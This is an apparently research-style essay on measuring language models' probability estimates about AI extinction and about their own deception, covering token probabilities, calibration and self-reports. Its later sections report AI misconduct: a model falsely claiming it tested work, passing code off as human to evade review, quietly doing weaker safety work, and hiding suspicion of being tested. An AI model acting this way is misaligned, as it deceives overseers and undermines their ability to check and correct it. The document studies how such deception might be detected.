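The Claude models favored Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral on average, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. The AI Bubble results could have an innocent explanation, since a model may think the user is asking whether that particular company is a good investment. That explanation doesn't apply to AGI Tweet, because the question explicitly covers any company. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models, since they developed most of their tests on Claude.

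Users would rarely learn of the bias from the model. In AI Bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that their number was skewed. Across both tests, an AI judge found such an admission in at most 3.2% of any model's reasoning (mostly summaries, since the companies hide the full text) and at most 1.7% of its final answers. In AGI Tweet, the models mostly didn't mention a conflict of interest.

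If naming Anthropic moves a forecast from 40% to 33.5%, the odds fall by about a quarter. The same change in odds would lower an estimate of 10% to 7.7%. That shift is modest compared with the disagreement among human experts but large compared with the differences among models.

Betley and colleagues didn't ask about extinction, and it is hard to predict which way a bias would shift answers to that question. A company benefits if people think its products are safe, but a company known for its work on safety may also benefit if people take the danger seriously. Swapping company names also reveals only the bias that a name triggers. If a bias in favor of the model's maker, or of AI in general, lowered the estimate equally under every version of the prompt, the test would not detect it.

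A system prompt can also change a model's estimates. In another of the group's tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after being told that a high or low answer would send money to a good cause. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat app cut the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. Kauk used no system prompt, so the same models might give different estimates of extinction risk in the app.

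### Asking for an expert's answer

Giving the model an expert role can be useful when it is meant to replace experts who are scarce. Murray, of the research organization SaferAI, and colleagues wanted to know how much AI would increase the damage from cyberattacks. One of their nine attack scenarios required 50 estimates from each expert. They approached 43 specialists for it, and nine agreed to take part. For all nine scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

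For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the model of the attack, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times higher in some cases.

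The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. All five were the same model with different instructions, so this may not be real agreement. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasts. For example, five personas with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Separate models may not be very independent either. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of the matches.

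Murray and colleagues wanted the model to imitate experts, and they could check the imitation against real ones. But if a researcher wants a model's own credence in an AI catastrophe, giving it an expert role changes the question to what an AI researcher would say. A model whose own credence in extinction was near zero could correctly answer "around 5%", just as an atheist can explain what a bishop would say about heaven. The answer also depends on which expert the researcher chooses. A prompt that tells the model to answer as Yudkowsky should produce a very high number, and one that tells it to answer as a skeptic should produce a very low one. Both could be accurate imitations.

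Some of the simulated experts' estimates in the cyber study look wrong even without comparing them with human estimates. Each prompt described a hypothetical AI that could complete a given task and every easier one, so an AI that could also complete a harder task should help attackers at least as much. Yet for some parts of the attack, the simulated experts estimated that the more capable AI would help less. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts' total rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once.

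### Checks that need no outcome

Probabilities have to fit together, and researchers can check whether they do without waiting for an outcome. Three rules apply directly to extinction:

- The probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- Extinction by 2100 can't be less likely than extinction by 2050, because the later deadline includes the earlier one.
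- Extinction can't be more likely than "extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment".

Suppose a model gives these four answers, each averaged over many runs in separate conversations.

| Statement | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 4% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 10% |
| AI does not cause human extinction by 2100 | 80% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 8% |

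The answers follow the rule about deadlines but break the other two. The direct answer for extinction by 2100 is 10%, the answer to the opposite statement implies 20%, and the last answer implies at most 8%. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a way to score such failures. They treat the probabilities as prices for bets and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. If p is the probability given to a statement and q the probability given to its opposite, the score is

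−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1, and the researchers count 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01. The invented answers of 10% and 80% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.02 because the difference between 10% and 20% is more serious than the difference between 40% and 50%.

In Opper's poll, GPT-5.1 gave 10–20% for a catastrophic outcome by 2100 and 7–12% for a truly existential one. The existential figure is lower, as it should be, but GPT-5.1 wrote both figures in one reply, where it is easy to make them consistent. Pollsters should ask the two questions in separate conversations.

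Human experts can fail these checks too. The surveyed AI researchers, as a group, gave a higher probability to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first. A model could also pass the checks and still be wrong, because 0.01% and 99.99% add up to 100%, and so do 10% and 90%.

Coherence is some evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions that had since resolved, and the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they targeted but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

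## What do token probabilities measure?

A stated probability exists only if the model writes one. A researcher who can read token probabilities doesn't need a reply at all. They give the model a prompt such as "Will AI cause human extinction? Answer Yes or No", stop it before it writes anything, and look up how likely "Yes" and "No" are as the next token. Other tokens take part of the probability, so the researcher rescales the two:

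P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The researcher does the same for the option letters in a multiple-choice question. Kauk collected only stated numbers, so the extinction figures below are invented.

### What the formula throws away

Here are the first-token probabilities of two hypothetical models.

| Model | "Yes" | "No" | Everything else | Formula gives | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 25% | 92% |
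| B | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 25% | 4% |

Model B nearly always answers directly, with "No" three times as often as "Yes". Model A nearly always starts a caveat, so its overall rate of "Yes" could be anywhere from 2%, if every caveat ends in "so, no", to 94%, if every caveat ends in "so, yes". The 25% share of "Yes" among model A's direct answers is also sensitive to small changes. Moving 0.02 of probability from caveats to "Yes" raises it to 40%, but raises model B's share only to about 27%.

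Real models can be as lopsided as model A. *SDialog* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B gets a harmful request, the token "I", which usually opens "I'm sorry" or "I can't", has a probability of about 0.95. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) links non-answers in Qwen3-1.7B to the openings "As" and "There". Such openings make a non-answer likely but don't guarantee one.

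Anyone who publishes a figure from this formula should therefore publish the discarded share too. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tracks this share with an "other" category, which holds all the probability not assigned to the listed tokens.

Keeling and Street point out that "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" are also affirmative answers, so a researcher should at least add up the probabilities of the synonyms. That solves only part of the problem, since the vocabulary also contains "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". One would expect a model with a credence of 10% to answer "unlikely", but the formula ignores that word. There is no obvious way to include it, because the word expresses one degree of confidence and its token probability is a second number on a different scale. Keeling and Street see no principled way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

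### When the token and the reply disagree

In the best-known test of this method, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions from American opinion surveys, ten times each with the options shuffled. Each time, they compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its full reply, as identified by a classifier that was 99% accurate in tests.

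The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused much but not all of the mismatch. The method also failed on a benchmark of exam-style questions, where mismatch rates ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios, but the researchers could still grade the answers taken from its first-token probabilities.

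The prompt's format could also largely determine the result. When the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2. With an instruction to start with a single letter, it picked C 32% of the time.

These models are old. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-weight models, including the newer Qwen3. They had the models answer political questions as particular survey respondents, and compared eight ways of extracting the answers. They also checked whether a model's answer stayed the same when they reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software limited the written answer to the listed options. Ahnert and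 colleagues advise against token-probability methods. But they compared the models' answers with human answers, so they didn't measure how often a model's first token contradicts its own reply.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that refusals in two newer 8-billion-parameter models depend more on whether the prompt asks for a letter or an open answer than on the subject. There seems to be no comparable count of mismatches for the leading commercial models of 2026.

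### The best answer is not a probability

Even if the token and the reply always matched, P(Yes) wouldn't be the probability of extinction, or even the model's credence in it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why by separating three things that a token probability might describe: how people write, what the best response is, and how often an event happens.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, writers may still mention heads more or less often than that. Someone predicting the next toss should say "heads" every time, because no other policy is right more often. Only someone asked for the probability has a reason to say "60%".

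The extinction question works the same way. A model that puts the chance of extinction at 8% gives its best yes-or-no answer by saying "No" in every run, and so does a model that puts it at 40%. Both should have a P(Yes) of zero. A model that instead said "Yes" in 8% of its replies would reveal its credence to a researcher who counted them, but it would also tell about one user in twelve, without qualification, that AI will wipe out humanity.

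Token probabilities also depend on wording, style and what people choose to mention. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend cite research showing that language models are biased toward calling bananas green. Text about AI risk may be similarly skewed, because people who expect nothing unusual to happen have little reason to write about it.

Then there is the habit of assent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that post-training can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A researcher can estimate a constant bias of this kind by asking the question both ways. Suppose the formula gives 40% for "Will AI cause human extinction?" and 80% for "Will humanity avoid extinction from AI?" The odds of "Yes" are 0.67 and 4. If assent multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the same factor a in both cases, and the odds of extinction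 without it are o, then

o × a = 0.67 and a / o = 4

This gives a = 1.63 and o = 0.41, or a probability of 29%. The correction removes a bias only if it is equally strong in both wordings, and it doesn't turn a preference for one answer into a credence.

### Reading the numbers instead

Token probabilities are more useful when the prompt asks for a percentage. The researcher reads the probability of each number the model might write and takes the weighted average. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, give the formula, which in plain notation is

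estimate = Σ (p_i × n_i) / Σ p_i

where n_i is a number and p_i is the probability of its token. The hypothetical model from earlier that writes "5" with probability 66.5%, "10" with 24.5% and "20" with 9.0% has an estimate of 7.6%. The same probabilities give a standard deviation of 4.4 points. That is how much the model's replies vary, and nobody should report it as a range for the risk.

The average keeps information that is lost when only the most likely token is used. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models judge the quality of texts, and the average was more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. The evidence for forecasting is weaker. Soru and Marshall's system did better than GPT-4o alone on 72 forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.186 against 0.236, but it also searched the news and corrected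 its outputs using past results, so the averaging may have contributed little.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model splits numbers into digits, because a first token of "1" may be the start of 1%, 10% or 15%. The researcher then has to check each possible continuation, but commercial services usually return probabilities only along the one the model generated.

A third procedure, which needs no token probabilities, is to sample many complete replies and average the numbers in them, as Kauk did with five runs per setting. The table compares the procedures for a hypothetical model that always gives the more likely yes-or-no answer. When asked for a percentage, this model writes "5" in 40% of runs and "10" in 60%.

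| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 0% |
| Sample 100 yes-or-no replies and count "Yes" | 0% |
| Read the probabilities of "5" and "10" and average | 8% |
| Sample 100 percentages and average | 8%, give or take a quarter of a point |

Sampling settings can distort the result. Besides temperature, many services let users restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. If the model in the table were restricted to the smallest set of tokens that covers half the probability, it would write "10" every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no such cutoff as the least arbitrary choice, because those settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned. They still see no guarantee that the resulting distribution reflects a credence.

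### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated and that post-training made them much less so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open-weight models. To test whether the training or the chat format caused the loss of calibration, they also gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models.

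The researchers grouped answers by the probability the model gave them, then compared each group's probability with the share of its answers that were correct. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
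| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The models' probabilities became a worse guide to which of their answers were right, mostly because of training and slightly because of the chat format. Their accuracy meanwhile rose by 3.7 points on average.

The likely reason is that the two stages of training reward different things. Suppose that "No" is the right answer to 70% of some group of questions that the model can't tell apart. A model that learns to predict text does best by giving "No" a probability of 70%. Now suppose the developer rewards each correct reply with one point. A model that says "No" with probability q earns, on average,

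0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q is 1. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so the probabilities don't go all the way, but the pressure is toward certainty.

Experiments on the separate training stages fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned only on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences was not. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), additional training on example answers restored the calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded in Qwen3-4B.

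According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the post-trained Gemma 4 31B puts almost all the probability on one opening token when given a school mathematics problem, yet it does about as well when forced to start with a different one. The base model's accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. So only the base model's probabilities gave some indication of which openings would work. Post-trained models can also give wrong tokens a high probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined cases in which a model started a wrong answer despite giving the right one a substantial probability. Base models of every size gave the wrong token a probability of around 0.30, while in post-trained models that probability rose with size.

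A P(Yes) of 0.1% from a chat model is therefore weak evidence of a 0.1% credence in extinction. It may mean only that "No" is the better answer and that training has removed most of the variation in the model's answers.

Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers should ask models to state a probability instead. That question matches the quantity of interest, but stated probabilities aren't always more accurate. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, the probability of the token for "true" was better calibrated than a stated percentage in all six chat models. Katherine Tian and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, so the ranking seems to depend on the models and the task. Neither result covers questions without a known answer.

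### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning it has just written. If that text ends with "so extinction is unlikely", "No" may have a probability of 99%, which doesn't reflect the earlier uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model would follow.

Suppose a model reasons its way to "No" in 90 of 100 runs and to "Yes" in 10, and gives its final answer token a probability of 99% each time. A researcher who reads P(Yes) after a single run gets 1% or 99%. The average over all the runs is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%, or 10.8%. So the researcher has to repeat the reasoning many times, and the token probabilities then add almost nothing to a count of the answers, which gives 10%.

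Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing in GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its score probabilities was 0.103 when it scored texts without reasoning and 0.039 when it wrote a brief explanation first. Scores based on the average were usually more accurate without the explanation.

Narrower probabilities aren't always worse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on ambiguous sentences that 100 people had labelled. Reasoning usually brought the models' probabilities closer to the split among the people. They also inserted one model's reasoning into another model. On one of their datasets, the inserted reasoning explained 99% of the variation in how often the top answer was right, but only 9% of the variation in how closely the whole set of probabilities matched the human split. The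 model that received the reasoning accounted for most of the rest. Reasoning determines which answer comes first but has much less influence on how the remaining probability is divided, and an estimate of a few percent depends on that division.

Estimating a model's confidence by counting its sampled answers after reasoning can also give wrong estimates. On grade-school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' most common answer was nearly always correct, although it made up far less than 100% of the sampled answers. Treating that share as the model's confidence would have underestimated how often that answer was correct.

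### Base models and the implied author

Base models haven't been trained to decline questions, so they seem to offer a way around refusals. They are also better calibrated than chat models, at least on exam questions and trivia. Several open-weight families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, have both base and chat versions. A researcher can give a base model the start of a sentence, such as "The probability that AI causes human extinction is", and read the probabilities it assigns to the numbers that might follow.

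Those probabilities describe how such a document would continue. Wagner and Abend treat a piece of text as the work of an agent with beliefs and aims, which the prompt only partly reveals. The model has to allow for every author who might have written the opening words:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(text | author)

Suppose the prompt could come from a skeptic, who would continue with "Yes" 2% of the time, or from a worried campaigner, who would do so 60% of the time. If the prompt makes the skeptic 70% likely, P(Yes) is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or 19.4%. Changing the title from "Notes on AI hype" to "Notes on AI risk" might make the campaigner 70% likely instead, which would raise P(Yes) to 42.6% even though the model's information about AI is the same.

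This is also why good calibration on trivia isn't reassuring here. When people write down the capital of France, most of them write "Paris", so a model that predicts the text also predicts the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that base models will be calibrated on questions that resemble the training data, if the model can estimate from the question alone how often it will give each answer. They compare the model's probabilities with the answers in such data, and on extinction those answers are opinions, not outcomes. A base model could match the distribution of those opinions perfectly and still be no guide to the risk.

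Researchers sometimes specify the author by opening with "The following forecast is by a panel with an excellent record". This is the role-playing prompt again, so the result is a prediction of what such a panel would write. It is more informative to try a dozen plausible authors and publish every result. If the figures run from 1% to 60%, they depend mostly on the prompt. If they stay between 5% and 10% even for authors with opposing views, something in the model keeps them there, though the cause could be a much-quoted survey.

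Base models can hedge too. One may well continue an article about AI risk with "a matter of fierce debate", so the researcher again has to report how much probability the model assigned to continuations without a number.

### Who can still read them?

Researchers can see every token probability in open-weight models, but companies that sell access to their models decide how many to release. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reported in June 2025 that ChatGPT provided at most five and Gemini provided none. In November 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to *Certain but not Probable?*. Access can change with each new model, so these reports are a poor guide to the flagship models of late 2026, and researchers need to check the documentation for the specific model they use.

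If a model has many ways to open a caveat, a list of the 20 most likely tokens may not include "Yes". The researcher then knows only that the probability of "Yes" is no higher than that of the last token listed. If that token has a probability of 0.001 and "No" has 0.06, the formula gives at most 1.6%. If "No" has only 0.002, the formula could give up to 33%.

When a company doesn't release token probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling, as Wagner and Abend note. Small probabilities take many samples to estimate. A hundred replies without a "Yes" are still compatible with a P(Yes) of 3%, and ruling out 1% takes about 300 such replies. At the price Kauk paid, roughly a cent per call, 300 calls would cost about $3 per model.

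## What can a model's answer about AI deception tell us?

Researchers can ask a chat model to forecast how likely advanced AI systems are to deceive their overseers, which is similar to the extinction question, or they can ask how likely it is that the model itself is deceiving its overseers. The methods described so far will produce a number for either question, but a deceptive model has an obvious reason to answer the second falsely.

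The two answers can also differ widely without contradiction. Suppose each of the 241 models in Kauk's sample had a 1% chance of being deceptive, independently of the others. The correct answer for each model about itself would be 1%, yet the chance that at least one of them is deceptive would be 1 − 0.99^241, or about 91%. Real models share training data and methods, which would lower the 91%, but the gap would remain large. A vague question such as "Is AI deceiving us?" could refer to the model answering or to any AI model.

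Both questions also need a definition of deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a developer's report on its new models' abilities and risks, describes a case in which Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't. In another case, Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. If incidents like these count as deception, the answer for that model is "yes". The harder question, and the one most people worried about AI catastrophe have in mind, is whether a model is hiding lasting aims that its developers would object to. In the rest of this section, "deceptive" means hiding such aims.

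There is little data even on the general question. Most models in Kauk's study chose loss of control as the cause of a catastrophe, and the prompt's description of that option included AIs that appear to be under control when they aren't. But it also included flawed objectives, drifting goals and power-seeking, so we can't tell how many models chose it because of deception. The question was also about what would cause a catastrophe if one occurred, so the answers don't measure how common deception is when no catastrophe follows.

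Surveys of people don't provide a probability that AIs will deceive their overseers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, none of which was about deception. The closest statement was that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 51% agreed. That figure is a share of experts, not a probability, and an AI could want to preserve itself without lying about it.

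### What a reply is worth as evidence

Suppose that a researcher puts the chance that a particular model is deceptive at 10% and then asks it. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the reply:

P(deceptive | reply) = 0.1 × d / (0.1 × d + 0.9 × h)

Here d is the probability that a deceptive model gives that reply, and h is the probability that an honest one does. All the rates in this table are invented.

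| Reply | Deceptive models give it | Honest models give it | Chance of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" | Always | Always | 10% |
| A refusal | 40% of the time | 20% of the time | 18% |
| Anything but a refusal | 60% of the time | 80% of the time | 8% |
| A refusal, with the two rates swapped | 20% of the time | 40% of the time | 5% |

The researcher has learned nothing from the reassuring "2%" in the first row, since a capable deceiver can work out what an honest model would answer and give the same answer. Company rules on honesty don't make the answer more trustworthy, because a deceptive model would already be breaking them.

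Nobody knows how often deceptive and honest models refuse, or even which kind refuses more. A deceptive model might refuse so that it isn't caught in a lie. It might also answer readily because refusing looks suspicious, while an honest model might refuse because it doubts that it can examine itself. To measure the rates, researchers would need models that they already knew to be deceptive in this sense, along with comparable honest ones.

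Asking again may not help either, because a model that refuses due to its training will probably keep refusing, whether it is deceptive or honest. Suppose 40% of deceptive models and 20% of honest models always refuse, and the rest never do. The first refusal then raises the chance of deception from 10% to 18%, and nine more leave it at 18%. If each refusal were instead independent, at the rates in the second row, ten in a row would multiply the odds of deception by 2^10 and raise the chance from 10% to 99%.

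A confession could be much stronger evidence. If 1 in 100 deceptive models admitted to deception and only 1 in 1,000 honest models falsely did so, an admission would raise the chance that the model is deceptive from 10% to 53%. But honest models may "confess" for other reasons, such as slipping into a science-fiction plot. If 1 in 100 of them did so as well, a confession would be no stronger evidence than the "2%" answer.

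### Refusals of gambles

The closest evidence on refusals about the model itself comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), in which models chose between a certain payoff and a gamble with even odds of a larger or smaller one. In some versions the payoff was in tokens (here a made-up currency, unrelated to the tokens of text), which went to the model itself, a human or another AI.

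Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time it was asked to choose for itself, even when the tokens bought nothing. It refused 69% of the choices for a human when no money was attached, and refused least often when choosing for another AI. Two earlier Anthropic models answered every call, 17,750 for Claude Opus 5 and 18,150 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5's refusals were probably reactions to wording, which makes them weak evidence that the newer model is guarded about itself. In a scenario offering a choice between two levels of autonomy for an AI system, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the certain option first. It also refused up to a third of the calls for some gambles with no story attached. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety filter, which returned a refusal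 code without a reason.

If a filter outside the model blocks a question, it blocks honest and deceptive models alike. In the example above, d and h would then be equal, and the chance of deception would stay at 10%. The 100% figure also comes from choices between gambles, not requests for a probability, so it can't be used as the missing refusal rate for "Are you deceiving us?"

The answers that models did give are no easier to interpret. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 chose a guarantee of making 14 decisions in 100 without human review over a gamble that averaged 45. Its stated reason was that oversight catches errors it can't always detect itself. A well-behaved model should answer this way, but a deceptive model would too if it recognized a test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered a guarantee of 34 decisions and took the gamble because 45 is more than 34. This isn't good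 evidence that they want autonomy, since both models decided nearly every scenario by arithmetic, whatever was at stake.

### Can models predict their own behavior?

A sincere answer is informative only if the model can describe itself with some accuracy. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models about the replies they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of its reply without writing the reply out. The researchers could then run the prompt to check the prediction.

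Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained other models on the same kind of examples to predict that model's behavior. If a model's self-knowledge came only from those examples, another equally capable model should have predicted its behavior just as well.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
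|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the outsider did, so it seems to have used information that the outsider lacked. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, its predictions shifted too, matching the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

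The advantage disappeared on tasks that look more like deception. The models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. When Llama had to predict whether it would give in to a user's hint or challenge, it was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Training in self-prediction also didn't clearly improve results on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A deceptive plan might unfold over weeks of work, so skill at predicting a single character of text is weak evidence that a model could foresee such a plan.

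### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Some models can describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behavior, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions. The models could then describe the behavior, although the training examples never named it.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff came closer to asking models about their own misalignment. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each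 stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, including honest to dishonest and aligned to misaligned.

On a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), the models' average self-rating was 0.04 before the bad training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with an AI judge's harmfulness scores. The self-ratings were therefore a usable warning for these models, although the results at individual training stages are less reassuring.

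| Training material | Measured harm, after bad training | Measured harm, after correction | Self-rated harm, after bad training | Self-rated harm, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The measured scores use only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so they can be compared with the self-ratings by how much they changed, but not by their levels. After correction, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell by 39% and their self-rated harmfulness by 77%. The mismatch came mainly from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings implied that the correction had largely worked even though they still gave harmful replies. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have stopped the correction too early.

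Vaugrante and colleagues also found that the answer format affected models' self-ratings. Of the four formats they used, the trivia models rated themselves worst when they had to choose between two words and best when they had to give a number. A researcher who asks a model for the probability that it is misaligned may therefore be using the format least likely to reveal a problem.

The training also made these models harmful without giving them a reason to hide anything. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic behavior might misreport what it can detect about itself. They also acknowledge that the training may simply have taught the models to describe themselves as bad, without any inspection of their internal states. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, which is another reason not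 to assume that a model's answers are sincere.

### Checking reports against the model's internal state

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has examined its internal state or made up a plausible description. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by changing the internal state directly. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a control text. The difference was a pattern representing "all caps". Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, which introduced the concept without putting it in the text, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

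In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting before its own reply contained any clue. But Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, did this only about 20% of the time, even when the pattern was added at the right place and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and may have invented other details in their replies.

One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that a self-description must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different. A model trained to call itself honest may be right, but its answer isn't grounded if it would still call itself honest when it had a hidden aim.

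The 20% figure also shows how little a sincere denial might be worth. Suppose that a hidden aim is present with a probability of 10%, that a sincere model would notice it 20% of the time, and that it would never raise a false alarm. If the model reports nothing, the chance of a hidden aim becomes

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) = 8.2%

This uses a detection rate from a very different task. Noticing a planted pattern may be easier or harder than noticing an aim that training has built into the model.

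Using a base model can sometimes get around refusals, but it doesn't get around this problem. According to Macar's summary of a 2026 follow-up on open-weight models, base models can't detect injected concepts, and the ability emerges during post-training. As with questions about extinction, a base model's completion would also reflect the views of an implied author, not the model's own.

### What system cards record

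Some models will give probabilities in answer to difficult questions about themselves, and developers sometimes publish them. *Anthropic Says Claude Might Be Conscious* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its chance of being conscious at 15–20% in three separate interviews before launch. Rathod (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview gave a 5–40% chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. But no published system card appears to include a model's estimate of the probability that it is misaligned or deceptive.

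The card for Mythos 5 includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's alignment assessment. Such a review can be useful even if the reviewer isn't trustworthy, because people can check any flaw it points out in a way they can't check a bare "2%". But a deceptive reviewer could leave out the flaws that matter most.

Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as unusually skeptical of its self-reports. In the welfare interviews, it repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence of its internal states. A deceptive model could make the same request to seem trustworthy, but the checks would still be useful. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. The company also found that the model doesn't always say so when it suspects it is being tested.

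Another check is to compare what a model says about itself with what it does. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 simulated investigations per model, in which another AI model probed the tested model and a judge model scored the tested model's behavior. One score measured how well the model's descriptions of itself matched its actions, especially on ethical decisions. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better on this score than earlier Claude models.

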